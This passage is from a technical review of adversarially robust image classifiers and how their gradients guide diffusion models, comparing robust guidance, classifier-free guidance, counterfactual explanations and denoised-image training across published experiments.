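- Excessively robust classifiers have also lost sensitivity along the manifold. They are inaccurate, and their gradients are less recognizable.

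A larger perturbation radius therefore does not always give better guidance. An excessive radius may also explain why strongly robust classifiers lost fine edges and details in the work of Rouhsedaghat and colleagues.

A smaller experiment tested the signal manifold idea. The group placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, so the letter carried no information about the label. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. The task is very simple, but the group knew exactly which part of each image was the distractor.

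Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, only the penalty argument and their measurements. They also use the diffusion model's gradient as a substitute for the ideal classifier's gradient, which nobody can compute for photographs.

A further limit is that they took gradients of the classifier's raw class scores, which the softmax then turns into probabilities, whereas guidance uses the gradient of log p(y|x). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the function. Such an addition can make the gradients of the raw scores look like anything, but it doesn't change the gradient of log p(y|x).

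The group's main comparison on CIFAR-10 summed the raw-score gradients of all ten classes. They found the same pattern with one class at a time, but a comparison based on log p(y|x) would be more directly relevant to guidance.

The explanation has nevertheless gained acceptance. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to justify using adversarially trained networks to identify meaningful changes to an image.

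### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows how off-manifold sensitivity affects guidance and what robustness does not correct. The data follow a normal distribution centered at zero, with variance 1 along x₁ and variance τ² = 0.01 along x₂, so they form a thin horizontal band. The x₁ direction runs along the manifold, and the x₂ direction, where the standard deviation is only 0.1, leads off it. The scorer is linear, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its gradient is (w₁, w₂) everywhere.

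Guidance at scale s adds s times the scorer's gradient to the prior's log-density gradient. The sum is

(−x₁ + s·w₁, −x₂/τ² + s·w₂)

It is zero at x₁ = s·w₁ and x₂ = s·w₂·τ², which is the center of the guided distribution. The table compares an ordinary scorer with a robust one at s = 20. Its last row gives the result without a prior, where plain gradient ascent starts at the origin and stops when x₁ reaches 1.

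| | Ordinary scorer, w = (1, 4) | Robust scorer, w = (0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold share of the squared gradient | 94% | 1.5% |
| Guided shift along x₁ | 20 (20 standard deviations) | 16 (16 standard deviations) |
| Guided shift along x₂ | 0.8 (8 standard deviations) | 0.02 (0.2 standard deviations) |
| x₂ after ascent alone to x₁ = 1 | 4 (40 standard deviations) | 0.125 (1.25 standard deviations) |

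Even with an exact prior, guidance from the ordinary scorer ends 8 standard deviations off the manifold. The robust scorer removes almost all of this error, so here it complements the prior. The benefit depends on the guidance scale. At s = 1, the ordinary scorer's off-manifold shift is only 0.4 standard deviations, so a robust scorer could improve on it only slightly.

The shift along x₁ remains large with both scorers. Robustness does not correct errors on the manifold. If x₁ stood for the amount of blue sky and the user wanted horses, the robust scorer would still add far too much sky. Even if x₁ were the right feature, a point 16 standard deviations from the center would be extremely unlikely under the data distribution. A smaller guidance scale or a more accurate scorer would help.

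Without the prior, the robust scorer keeps the point near the band over a short distance, while the ordinary scorer moves it off the band immediately. To that extent, a robust scorer can substitute for a prior, but it cannot bring back a point that is already off the manifold. At x₂ = 0.8, the prior's gradient along x₂ is −80, which pulls the point back strongly, while the robust scorer's is +0.1, which pushes it slightly further away.

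One can also change the guidance instead of the scorer. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that when data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, adding a scorer's plain gradient fails to preserve this structure. The paper instead applies the scorer to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image, computes the gradient through that estimate, and proves that the resulting guidance preserves the subspace structure. The prior then filters out the scorer's off-manifold errors, so the scorer's own robustness should matter less.

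### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without using perturbed images. They added a second term to the usual classification loss:

L(x, y) + λ Σ꜀ [1 − cos(∇ₓf꜀(x), g(x, c))]

Here f꜀ is the raw score for class c, g(x, c) is a target direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of f꜀ and g(x, c). The new term is smallest when every class's gradient points in its target direction. Unlike the gradient penalty, it does not depend on the gradient's length.

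Three of the four kinds of target were simple heuristics that pointed from the image x toward a representative of class c. The representative was one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the training image of that class nearest to x.

The fourth kind came from a diffusion model. Rearranging the identity behind guidance gives

∇ₓ log p(y|xₜ) = ∇ₓ log p(xₜ|y) − ∇ₓ log p(xₜ)

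so the difference between a model's class-conditional and unconditional log-density gradients estimates the gradient that a classifier should have. The group used a medium noise level. With too little noise the two gradients are almost equal, and with too much their difference has little to do with the image.

The first test of the idea used points along a line in the plane, where a gradient is aligned if it follows the line. A small network trained in the ordinary way classified every clean test point correctly, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was zero. When trained with nearest-neighbor targets, the network reached 75.5% accuracy under the same attack.

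On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean images | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned toward one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned toward class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned toward nearest neighbors | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
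| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four kinds of alignment made the classifier much more robust. The classifier trained with diffusion targets was nearly as robust to ℓ2 attacks as an adversarially trained one, but much less robust than the classifier trained for ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, it kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the classifier trained adversarially at radius 0.5. A larger λ made gradients look more meaningful and classifiers more robust.

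Gradient alignment did best where adversarial training was weak. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.3% for the better of two adversarially trained classifiers. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy there rose from 2.4% to 25.2% under ℓ2 attack and from zero to 5.5% under ℓ∞ attack.

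The experiments show that training for aligned gradients can cause robustness, but it is less certain that the perceptual quality of the gradients is responsible. Using a single arbitrary picture as the target gave almost 47% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, even though one picture is a poor guide to how every other image should change. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the gradient smooth and consistent from one image to the next. But the more principled diffusion targets gave the best results, which suggests that the content of the target matters too.

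Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a stronger effect on the full ImageNet data set with an even simpler target. They trained the gradient of a likely class to follow the edges in the image, which raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at radius 4 from zero to 35.0%. Because the target was the same for every class, a network could in principle have matched it by adding the same function to every raw score, which would not have changed its predictions. The gain in robustness indicates that the network did more than this.

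The same experiment shows that a network with more aligned gradients is not necessarily more robust. The size of the class gradients correlated with edge strength at 0.61 in the edge-trained network and 0.56 in the adversarially trained network, yet the adversarially trained network was far more robust, at 56.1%.

Alignment depends only on a gradient's direction, while robustness also depends on its length. In the two-dimensional example, a scorer with weights (8, 1) has the same alignment as one with weights (0.8, 0.1), but a given perturbation can change its output ten times as much. Adversarial training constrains both the length and the direction of the gradient. The average gradient of an ordinary Swin Transformer was about 100 times as long as that of an adversarially trained one.

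### Recognizable gradients with little robustness

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases a defense on the idea that a classifier is robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can interpret. The classifier receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and color changes added to each copy. It also combines predictions from many of its layers, with a rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident layer.

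Without adversarial training, the best versions reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8. These results were comparable to or better than the leading adversarially trained classifiers' results. Gradient attacks on the classifier changed images in recognizable ways and could generate images of a chosen class from scratch.

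The defense was much less robust than these figures suggested. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues argued that it masks its gradients. Its randomness and its method of combining predictions keep a standard attack from finding a good direction, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The team designed attacks for this defense that lowered its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

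These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced to a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the permitted change from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160 instead of 8. Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. In Fort's preliminary test with the correct limit, a stronger version of the classifier kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

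Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. Two pictures with a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence, and they can't explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

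The defense still has some robustness, since an ordinary classifier would have about zero accuracy under attack. But its gradients look far better than would be expected from its accuracy, probably because it uses several resolutions. The gradient with respect to a 4-by-4 copy becomes smooth, broad patches when it passes back to the full image. Adding up these patches at several scales produces patterns with some of the coarse structure of photographs, whether or not the classifier is robust.

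Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that following a scorer's gradients can produce recognizable images even when the scorer isn't robust. They expressed the change to an image as a sum of changes at different resolutions, then followed the gradients of ordinary pretrained classifiers and of CLIP. The sum over resolutions acts as a simple prior, so recognizable images don't prove that the scorer is robust.

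### Robust classifiers that still produce noise

Robustness does not guarantee recognizable images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli generated images from 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness, starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient until the classifier gave the target class more than 90% probability. One classifier had 43% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at radius 8, yet its images were unrecognizable for all ten classes. A classifier with 60% accuracy under attack produced a recognizable dog and horse. The one with 71% produced a recognizable dog, horse and deer, but most of its other images still looked like noise.

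They also estimated the number of independent directions in which the images of one class vary. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary classifier and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Recognizable images appeared only for the classes with the lowest numbers. Robust training therefore greatly reduces the set of images that a classifier accepts with confidence, but leaves it much larger than the set of realistic ones.

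These results look worse than those of Santurkar and colleagues, who started from blurred seeds instead of uniform noise. The starting point probably accounts for part of the difference, because the off-manifold explanation is about how a classifier behaves near realistic images, and uniform noise is far from them. If a classifier has merely stopped responding to off-manifold changes, its gradient will not remove noise already in the image, just as the robust scorer in the two-dimensional example could not pull a point back to the band.

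## A robust classifier guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model removes noise from an image, which a robust classifier's gradient does not do, so combining the two is the most direct test of whether robustness complements a prior. Ganz and Elad had already used a robust classifier to refine a generator's finished images, which raised the Inception Score of an improved BigGAN on CIFAR-10 from 9.48 to 9.61. Kawar and colleagues instead applied an adversarially robust classifier at every denoising step. It replaced the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on randomly noised images to guide their ImageNet diffusion model, which Kawar and colleagues left unchanged.

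### Accurate probabilities and inaccurate gradients

Their main objection to ordinary guidance is that cross-entropy, the usual training loss −log p(y|x), does not directly constrain a classifier's input gradient. They support this with Srinivas and Fleuret's proof, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that the gradients of the raw scores can change without affecting the loss. If hⱼ is the raw score for class j, adding the same function g(x) to every score gives the loss

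−(h_y + g) + log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ + g) = −h_y + log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

because g comes out of the logarithm and cancels.

This proof does not apply to guidance, because the gradient of log p(y|x) does not change either. A shorter argument in Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix is more relevant. They add a ripple a·sin(mx) to the loss, with a small amplitude a and high frequency m. If a is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. Two classifiers with almost the same loss can therefore give very different guidance.

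A classifier that reached the lowest possible expected loss would not have this freedom. Noised images can fall anywhere in the input space, so only the true probabilities minimize the loss, and they have the true gradient. Real training stops short of the minimum, and a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee a nearly correct gradient. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, prove that the gradient does converge if the classifier stays smooth, within a fixed bound, as its probabilities approach the true ones. The ripple violates that bound. An accurate classifier may therefore lack only smoothness, and adversarial training is one way to add it.

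Kawar and colleagues go further and argue that an adversarially trained classifier's gradients cannot vary freely, because the attack depends on the gradients and any change in them would change the training loss. This is wrong for both manipulations. Adding g to every raw score also leaves the loss at perturbed images unchanged, so the attack finds the same perturbation. A ripple changes the worst-case loss within the radius by at most the ripple's amplitude. Adversarial training does limit how far the loss can rise across the whole radius, which discourages slopes that stay steep over that distance, but experiments are needed to determine whether this improves guidance.

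Kawar and colleagues also cite Ho and Salimans's suspicion, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, that guidance improves the metrics by fooling the Inception network. They reply that a robust classifier's gradients do not count as attacks on the metric because they show features people recognize. That is too strong, since a robust classifier may make better pictures and also inflate the metric, as Santurkar and colleagues believed theirs had done. The human ratings therefore matter more than FID here.

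### Attacking images that are already noisy

An existing robust classifier would not have worked, since the guiding classifier receives partly denoised images and has to cope with every noise level. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained a time-dependent classifier, which takes the time step t as a second input. They used the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol and trained it from scratch on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Each training step works as follows:

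1. Take a labeled photograph, draw a random time step t, and add the corresponding amount of noise to get xₜ.
2. Run PGD on xₜ within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using at most seven steps of size 0.083.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image with its correct label.

The early stop in step 3 is crucial because heavily noised images are already hard to classify, and a full attack can make them too hard for the classifier to learn from early in training. At first the classifier mislabels almost everything, so most attacks stop before taking a step, and it trains mostly on images with noise alone. As it improves, attacks need more steps to fool it, and the training images gradually become harder.

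The rule probably also has the lasting effect of concentrating adversarial training at low and moderate noise levels. Near the noisy end of the process, even a fully trained classifier can do little better than guess, so the attack there will usually stop at once.

Pure noise at this image size has an ℓ2 length of about 222, more than 400 times the attack's radius of 0.5. But random noise almost never points in the direction that most harms the classifier's prediction, so the classifier can still learn something from the attack that it does not learn from noise.

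Kawar and colleagues first checked the gradients by eye. On validation photographs at several noise levels, the robust classifier's gradients highlighted the object's main features and were much less noisy than the ordinary classifier's. The team also ran a seven-step targeted attack with a radius of 100 on clean photographs, and the images made using the robust classifier fit the target class better than those made using the ordinary one.

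### Automatic measures and human ratings

The main comparison used 50,000 images from each method, 50 for every ImageNet class, each generated in 250 denoising steps. The guidance scale was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, the values that had given each its best results.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
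| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Adding the ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and making it robust lowered FID by another 0.12. Kawar and colleagues give no estimate of random variation, so it is hard to know whether the 0.12 difference is due to chance. Precision rose but recall fell, which means the images were individually closer to real ones but less varied.

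The gain may be small partly because the ordinary classifier had already been trained on noisy images. Kaur and colleagues had found that noise alone makes gradients partly recognizable, so the comparison is between partly aligned gradients and more aligned ones. Different teams also trained the two classifiers, so they may differ in more than robustness.

The human ratings show a clearer preference. The team drew 200 class labels at random and generated one image per label with each classifier, starting from the same random seed. Raters saw each pair side by side with the class name and chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the description, or answered that the two were the same. Between 19 and 36 people rated each pair.

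Most raters who chose a side preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs (123) and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5% (63), with ties in the rest. That difference is far too large to be chance, but most of the majorities were modest. Of the 5,018 individual answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one, so the robust classifier received about 55% of the answers that expressed a preference. At least about 80% of the raters who chose a side agreed on the robust classifier's image in 21.5% of pairs and on the ordinary classifier's in 8.5%. By that standard, the remaining 70% of pairs showed no clear preference.

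Kawar and colleagues also show a handful of pairs in which the image guided by the ordinary classifier had better lighting, color saturation or focus than the one guided by the robust classifier.

The survey supports a real but moderate improvement in single images. It could not measure the loss of variety, because raters never saw many images of one class together. This matters because the robust classifier ran at the higher guidance scale, and stronger guidance generally makes single images more typical of their class. Raters might also have preferred the ordinary classifier's images at scale 1 to its images at scale 0.5.

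### Separating robustness from guidance strength

Kawar and colleagues' appendix helps to separate the two effects, because it gives precision and recall on ImageNet for both classifiers over a range of scales:

| Guidance scale | Ordinary, precision | Ordinary, recall | Robust, precision | Robust, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
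| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The robust classifier does at least as well as the ordinary one on both measures at every scale, so its lower recall in the main comparison comes from the higher scale, not from robustness.

However, the two classifiers' gradients may differ in length, so equal scales may not give equally strong guidance, and it is fairer to compare the classifiers at equal precision. At a precision of 0.77, recall is 0.60 with the robust classifier and 0.59 with the ordinary one. At a precision of 0.86, recall is 0.47 with the robust classifier and 0.37 with the ordinary one. The robust classifier's advantage is thus negligible under weak guidance but substantial under strong guidance. This matches the two-dimensional example, where the ordinary scorer's off-manifold error grew with the guidance scale.

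This is better evidence for robustness than the FID result, although precision and recall, like FID, depend on a neural network's features. It also suggests why the FID gain was so small. FID penalizes a loss of variety, so it favors weak guidance, where the choice of classifier matters least.

The team's experiments on CIFAR-10 had tighter controls but found almost nothing to improve. They trained a class-conditional diffusion model, an ordinary noise-trained classifier and several robust classifiers of similar design, then measured FID on 10,000 images:

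| Guidance scale | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.0625 | 7.65 | 7.62 |
| 0.125 | 7.62 | 7.58 |
| 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.87 | 7.79 |

The robust classifier was better at all four scales, so tuning the ordinary classifier's scale did not eliminate the difference. But guidance of either kind lowered FID by less than 0.1. The comparison also slightly favors the robust classifier because it was the best of 15 the team trained with different radii, norms and numbers of attack steps. Across all 15, FID at scale 0.25 averaged 7.63, against 7.65 for the ordinary classifier, and 12 of the 15 beat it, so the advantage seems consistent but tiny. Radius also made little difference, since FID stayed between 7.60 and 7.67 for every setting.

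Kawar and colleagues also see theoretical support in their best ImageNet scale being exactly 1, because other scales do not in general correspond to a valid probability distribution. But the identity behind guidance gives a scale of 1 only when the diffusion model is unconditional. Their model received the class label as an input, so it already estimated the gradient of log p(x|y), and the correct scale under the identity was 0. Ho and Salimans point out that guiding a class-conditional model at scale s is theoretically the same as guiding an unconditional one at scale s + 1. The best scales were therefore equivalent to 2 for the robust classifier and 1.5 for the ordinary one, and both give the class more weight than the identity does.

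The class label also limits what the experiment can show because the diffusion model could produce the right class without help, so the classifier only had to sharpen the result. A robust classifier might matter more if it had to supply all the information about the class.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans answered their own question about fooled metrics by removing the classifier. In classifier-free guidance, a single diffusion network trains on labeled images, but the label is missing for a random share of them, and shares of 10% and 20% worked best. The network thereby learns to predict the noise ε both with and without the label. At each denoising step, the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

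ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, y) − w · ε(xₜ)

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance. Up to a factor that depends on the noise level, the difference between the two predictions estimates the gradient of log p(y|xₜ), which a classifier would otherwise supply. Ganz, Kawar and Elad used the same difference as a training target for aligned gradients. The generative model thus acts as its own classifier, whose gradient comes from modeling images instead of telling classes apart.

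Classifier-free guidance also improved FID and the Inception Score, so a sampler can improve both without following a classifier's gradient. This counters the strongest version of the suspicion, but a classifier's gradient could still inflate some of classifier guidance's gains.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 2.43 in 256 steps, better than the robust classifier's 2.85. But it runs the diffusion network twice per step, so Ho and Salimans consider 128 steps the fair comparison for speed. With 128 steps, its best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than with either classifier. These results don't show which kind of guidance is better, partly because the underlying diffusion models also differed. Without guidance, Ho and Salimans's model had an FID of 7.27 in 256 steps, while the one that Kawar and colleagues used had 5.91.

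Classifier-free guidance has a clear practical advantage over robust guidance because it is simpler. It needs one extra line of code in training and no second network, whereas robust guidance needs a classifier for noisy images and up to seven attack steps for each training image. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2026) calls classifier-free guidance the "de-facto standard".

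Zhao and Schwing's experiments still support the premise that the classifier matters. They trained a diffusion model on single numbers from two narrow classes centered at −1 and 1, and guided it with either a linear or a nonlinear classifier. With the same diffusion model and starting noise, the samples followed entirely different paths under the two classifiers. Both classifiers pushed samples away from the decision boundary, where the classes are equally likely. The experiments did not include an adversarially trained classifier, so they do not show whether robustness gives better paths.

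### What a separate classifier still offers

The main remaining advantage of a separate classifier is flexibility. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) notes that classifier-free guidance works only for conditions the diffusion model saw in training, while a new classifier can add conditions to an existing model. The "robust" classifiers in that paper are trained on noisy images. Kawar and colleagues also say that a user can request several classes in one image by summing their gradients, and argue that classifier-free guidance would need a separate label for every combination. This advantage is smaller than they suggest, because classifier-free guidance can also combine classes by summing the differences between the conditional and unconditional predictions for each label.

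Guidance needs a separate classifier when the aim is to understand that classifier. A visual counterfactual explanation shows how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to give it another label. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) makes such images by adding noise to a photograph, up to the middle of the diffusion process, and then denoising it under guidance. The classifier's gradient pulls the image toward the new class, and a penalty on the distance from the original keeps the change small. The diffusion model is unconditional, so the classifier must supply all the class information.

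Guidance worked here only when the classifier was robust. An ordinary Swin Transformer barely changed how the photographs looked, even though it assigned one of the results to the new class with 99% confidence. The diffusion prior alone did not prevent adversarial changes. With the same prior, a robust ResNet-50 turned a ladybug into a realistic weevil. Ordinary classifiers are particularly unsuited to this task because the distance penalty favors the smallest change that raises the classifier's confidence, and adversarial perturbations are very small.

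Augustin and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that uses a robust classifier and no generative model. Their images were more realistic by FID, and participants in a user study found their features more meaningful. The robust classifier and the generative prior therefore each benefited from the other.

To explain ordinary classifiers as well, the method combines the ordinary classifier's gradient with the robust classifier's. When the robust gradient points too far away from the ordinary one, the method projects it onto a cone around the ordinary gradient. The projected gradient still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence but keeps as much of the robust direction as possible.

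Later researchers found that the robust classifier dominates this combination. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the two gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so the projection was almost always active. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), the method produced meaningful changes even for a random classifier, whose gradients carry no information about the class. This is a serious fault in a method meant to explain the ordinary classifier, and it suggests that the recognizable features came from the robust one.

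### Later uses of robust guidance

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) later applied this combination to retinal images in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They generated images of how a healthy eye would look with a disease, and how a diseased eye would look if healthy. They trained an unconditional diffusion model on retinal images, along with ordinary and adversarially robust classifiers. The robust classifiers gave more useful gradients but were considerably less accurate, so the team used the cone projection to retain the ordinary classifier's greater accuracy in recognizing disease.

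Experts asked to pick out the generated image from a set could not distinguish generated color photographs of the retina from real ones. They did better than chance on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The study tested the whole system and did not isolate the contribution of robustness.

Kawar and colleagues had proposed extending their method to CLIP, so that a text prompt could replace the class label. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, did so with a version of CLIP that they had trained both adversarially and to recognize unrealistic images. At each of 25 denoising steps, they moved the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, toward a better match with the prompt T:

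x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + s · ∇ cos(f_image(x̂₀), f_text(T))

The two functions f are CLIP's encoders for images and text, and cos measures how similar their outputs are. This guidance turned unconditional ImageNet models into text-guided ones. Ganz and Elad show only example images of the results, with no FID, no human ratings and no comparison with classifier-free guidance. Because the training combined two objectives, the examples also cannot show how much adversarial training contributed.

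Researchers have applied robust guidance to new tasks, but apparently not to the largest generators. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Kawar and colleagues' controlled comparison on a modern text-to-image model, where classifier-free guidance would be the main baseline.

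## Ordinary classifiers held in check by a generative prior

Robust guidance fixes the scorer and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. The alternative is to use an ordinary classifier and rely on the diffusion model to keep the classifier's errors out of the image. This would be convenient, because ordinary classifiers are usually more accurate than robust ones and need no adversarial training. But even with a diffusion prior, the ordinary Swin Transformer used by Augustin and colleagues became 99% confident in a picture that had barely changed. How well the prior prevents such errors depends a lot on how it is connected to the classifier.

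### Giving the classifier a denoised image

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on the noisy images that occur during diffusion. Philipp Vaeth and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. They trained two small classifiers, one on clean images and one on noised images, to recognize women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They call the second classifier "robust", but only in the sense that it was trained on noised images.

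The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise levels. Guidance with it failed completely because its gradients pushed the image too far off course for the diffusion model to correct.

A known remedy is to show the classifier an estimate of the finished image. The diffusion model predicts the noise ẑ in the current image xₜ, and subtracting it gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ẑ) / √αₜ

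The sampler still needs the gradient with respect to xₜ, so it has to compute the gradient through the diffusion network as well as the classifier, which takes much more memory. The estimate restored most of the lost accuracy, but the gradient still changed abruptly from one denoising step to the next. Vaeth and colleagues therefore replaced each new gradient g with a moving average v:

v ← β · v + (1 − β) · g

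With β = 0.99, the best setting reported, each new gradient contributes 1%, so the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. The average starts at zero, which keeps guidance weak at the beginning, when the image is almost pure noise and the gradients are least reliable.

Over the less noisy half of the process, the averaged gradients were about as stable as the noise-trained classifier's. This stability is weak evidence of their quality, since a moving average changes slowly whatever goes into it. The generated images are a better test, and the group evaluated them with a class FID, which compares them only with real images of the target class.

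On CelebA, the ordinary classifier with both remedies reached a class FID of 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier at any guidance scale. SportBalls is a synthetic dataset in which each image shows one of three kinds of ball on a white background, and the aim was to generate baseballs. Guidance raised the share of images that the classifier labeled baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the class FID from 155.2 to 18.5. On CelebA-HQ, which has larger photographs of faces, the group guided a diffusion model that others had trained. The classifier labeled more than 99% of the results as women, and the class FID fell by 7.5, though this test used only 1,024 images.

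The accuracy figures are weak evidence because they come from the same classifier that guided the generation, and adversarial examples would also score well on it. The class FID is more informative. But the tasks were easy. They had only two or three classes, and the diffusion models were trained only on faces or balls, so guidance from an ordinary classifier only had to select among the few kinds of image that the prior could already make. The guidance scale also needed tuning for each data set, and the best values ranged from 10 to 150.

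### How the denoiser filters the gradient

The denoised estimate restores the classifier's accuracy and also changes the direction of the gradient, as *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) shows with a short calculation. Suppose the noisy image is x = m + σz, where m is the clean image and z is standard normal noise. An ideal denoiser outputs x̂, the average of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is the classifier's gradient at x̂ multiplied by the matrix J of derivatives of x̂ with respect to x.

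A small change in x makes some clean images more plausible and others less. The gradient of log p(m|x) with respect to x is (m − x̂)/σ², so

J = E[m (m − x̂)ᵀ | x] / σ² = Cov[m | x] / σ²

The matrix is the covariance of the plausible clean images, divided by the noise variance. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by it stretches the gradient along directions in which those images differ, such as the shape of an ear, and shrinks it along all others. The images hardly differ in static, so the denoiser removes most of it from the gradient.

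The earlier two-dimensional example shows how strong this filter is. The data had variance 1 along the manifold and 0.01 off it, and the ordinary scorer's gradient was (1, 4), with 94% of its squared length off the manifold. For normally distributed data, the filter multiplies each component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the data in that direction:

| Noise level σ | Filtered gradient | Off-manifold share |
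|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.04) | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 2.00) | 80% |
| 0 | (1, 4) | 94% |

The prior corrects the ordinary scorer almost completely while the image is noisy, but barely at all near the end of sampling. The sampler makes only small changes by then, but adversarial perturbations are small too. This may be why guidance from an ordinary classifier can still add them when the classifier is given only denoised estimates.

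Sastry and colleagues displayed such filtered gradients for ImageNet photographs and found recognizable features of the object, which they attribute to the denoiser's matrix and not to the classifier. A gradient can therefore look perceptually aligned because of the prior, even if the classifier is not robust.

### Training the classifier on denoised images

*DiffAug* mainly proposes using the prior earlier, while the classifier is still learning. Each training step takes a labeled photograph, adds a random amount of noise, removes it with a single denoising step of a diffusion model, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. The resulting images lie close to the data manifold but vary in quality from nearly perfect to unrecognizable.

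If a lot of noise is added to a picture, its label may no longer fit after denoising. Some denoised pictures of a dog looked more like buildings. Sastry and colleagues argue that this does little harm because such pictures are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about them. Denoising in many steps would produce sharp pictures with wrong labels, which would be more misleading. In their tests, classifiers trained this way did become less confident as the noise level rose.

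The method made classifiers moderately more robust to ordinary image corruption. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and fog, a ResNet-50's accuracy at the highest severity rose from 17.9% to 20.9%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76%. Averaging the predictions over several denoised copies of each test image raised accuracy on corrupted images further, to 32.2%. The same averaging gave 27.1% without the new training, so most of this gain came from using the prior at test time.

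Sastry and colleagues measured adversarial robustness by certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly under any perturbation up to a given ℓ2 radius. They used a variant of randomized smoothing that denoises each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their training raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy from 36.3% to 40.3% at the smallest radius and from 8.1% to 11.0% at the largest. The guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together, so these figures do not show that the classifier is robust on its own.

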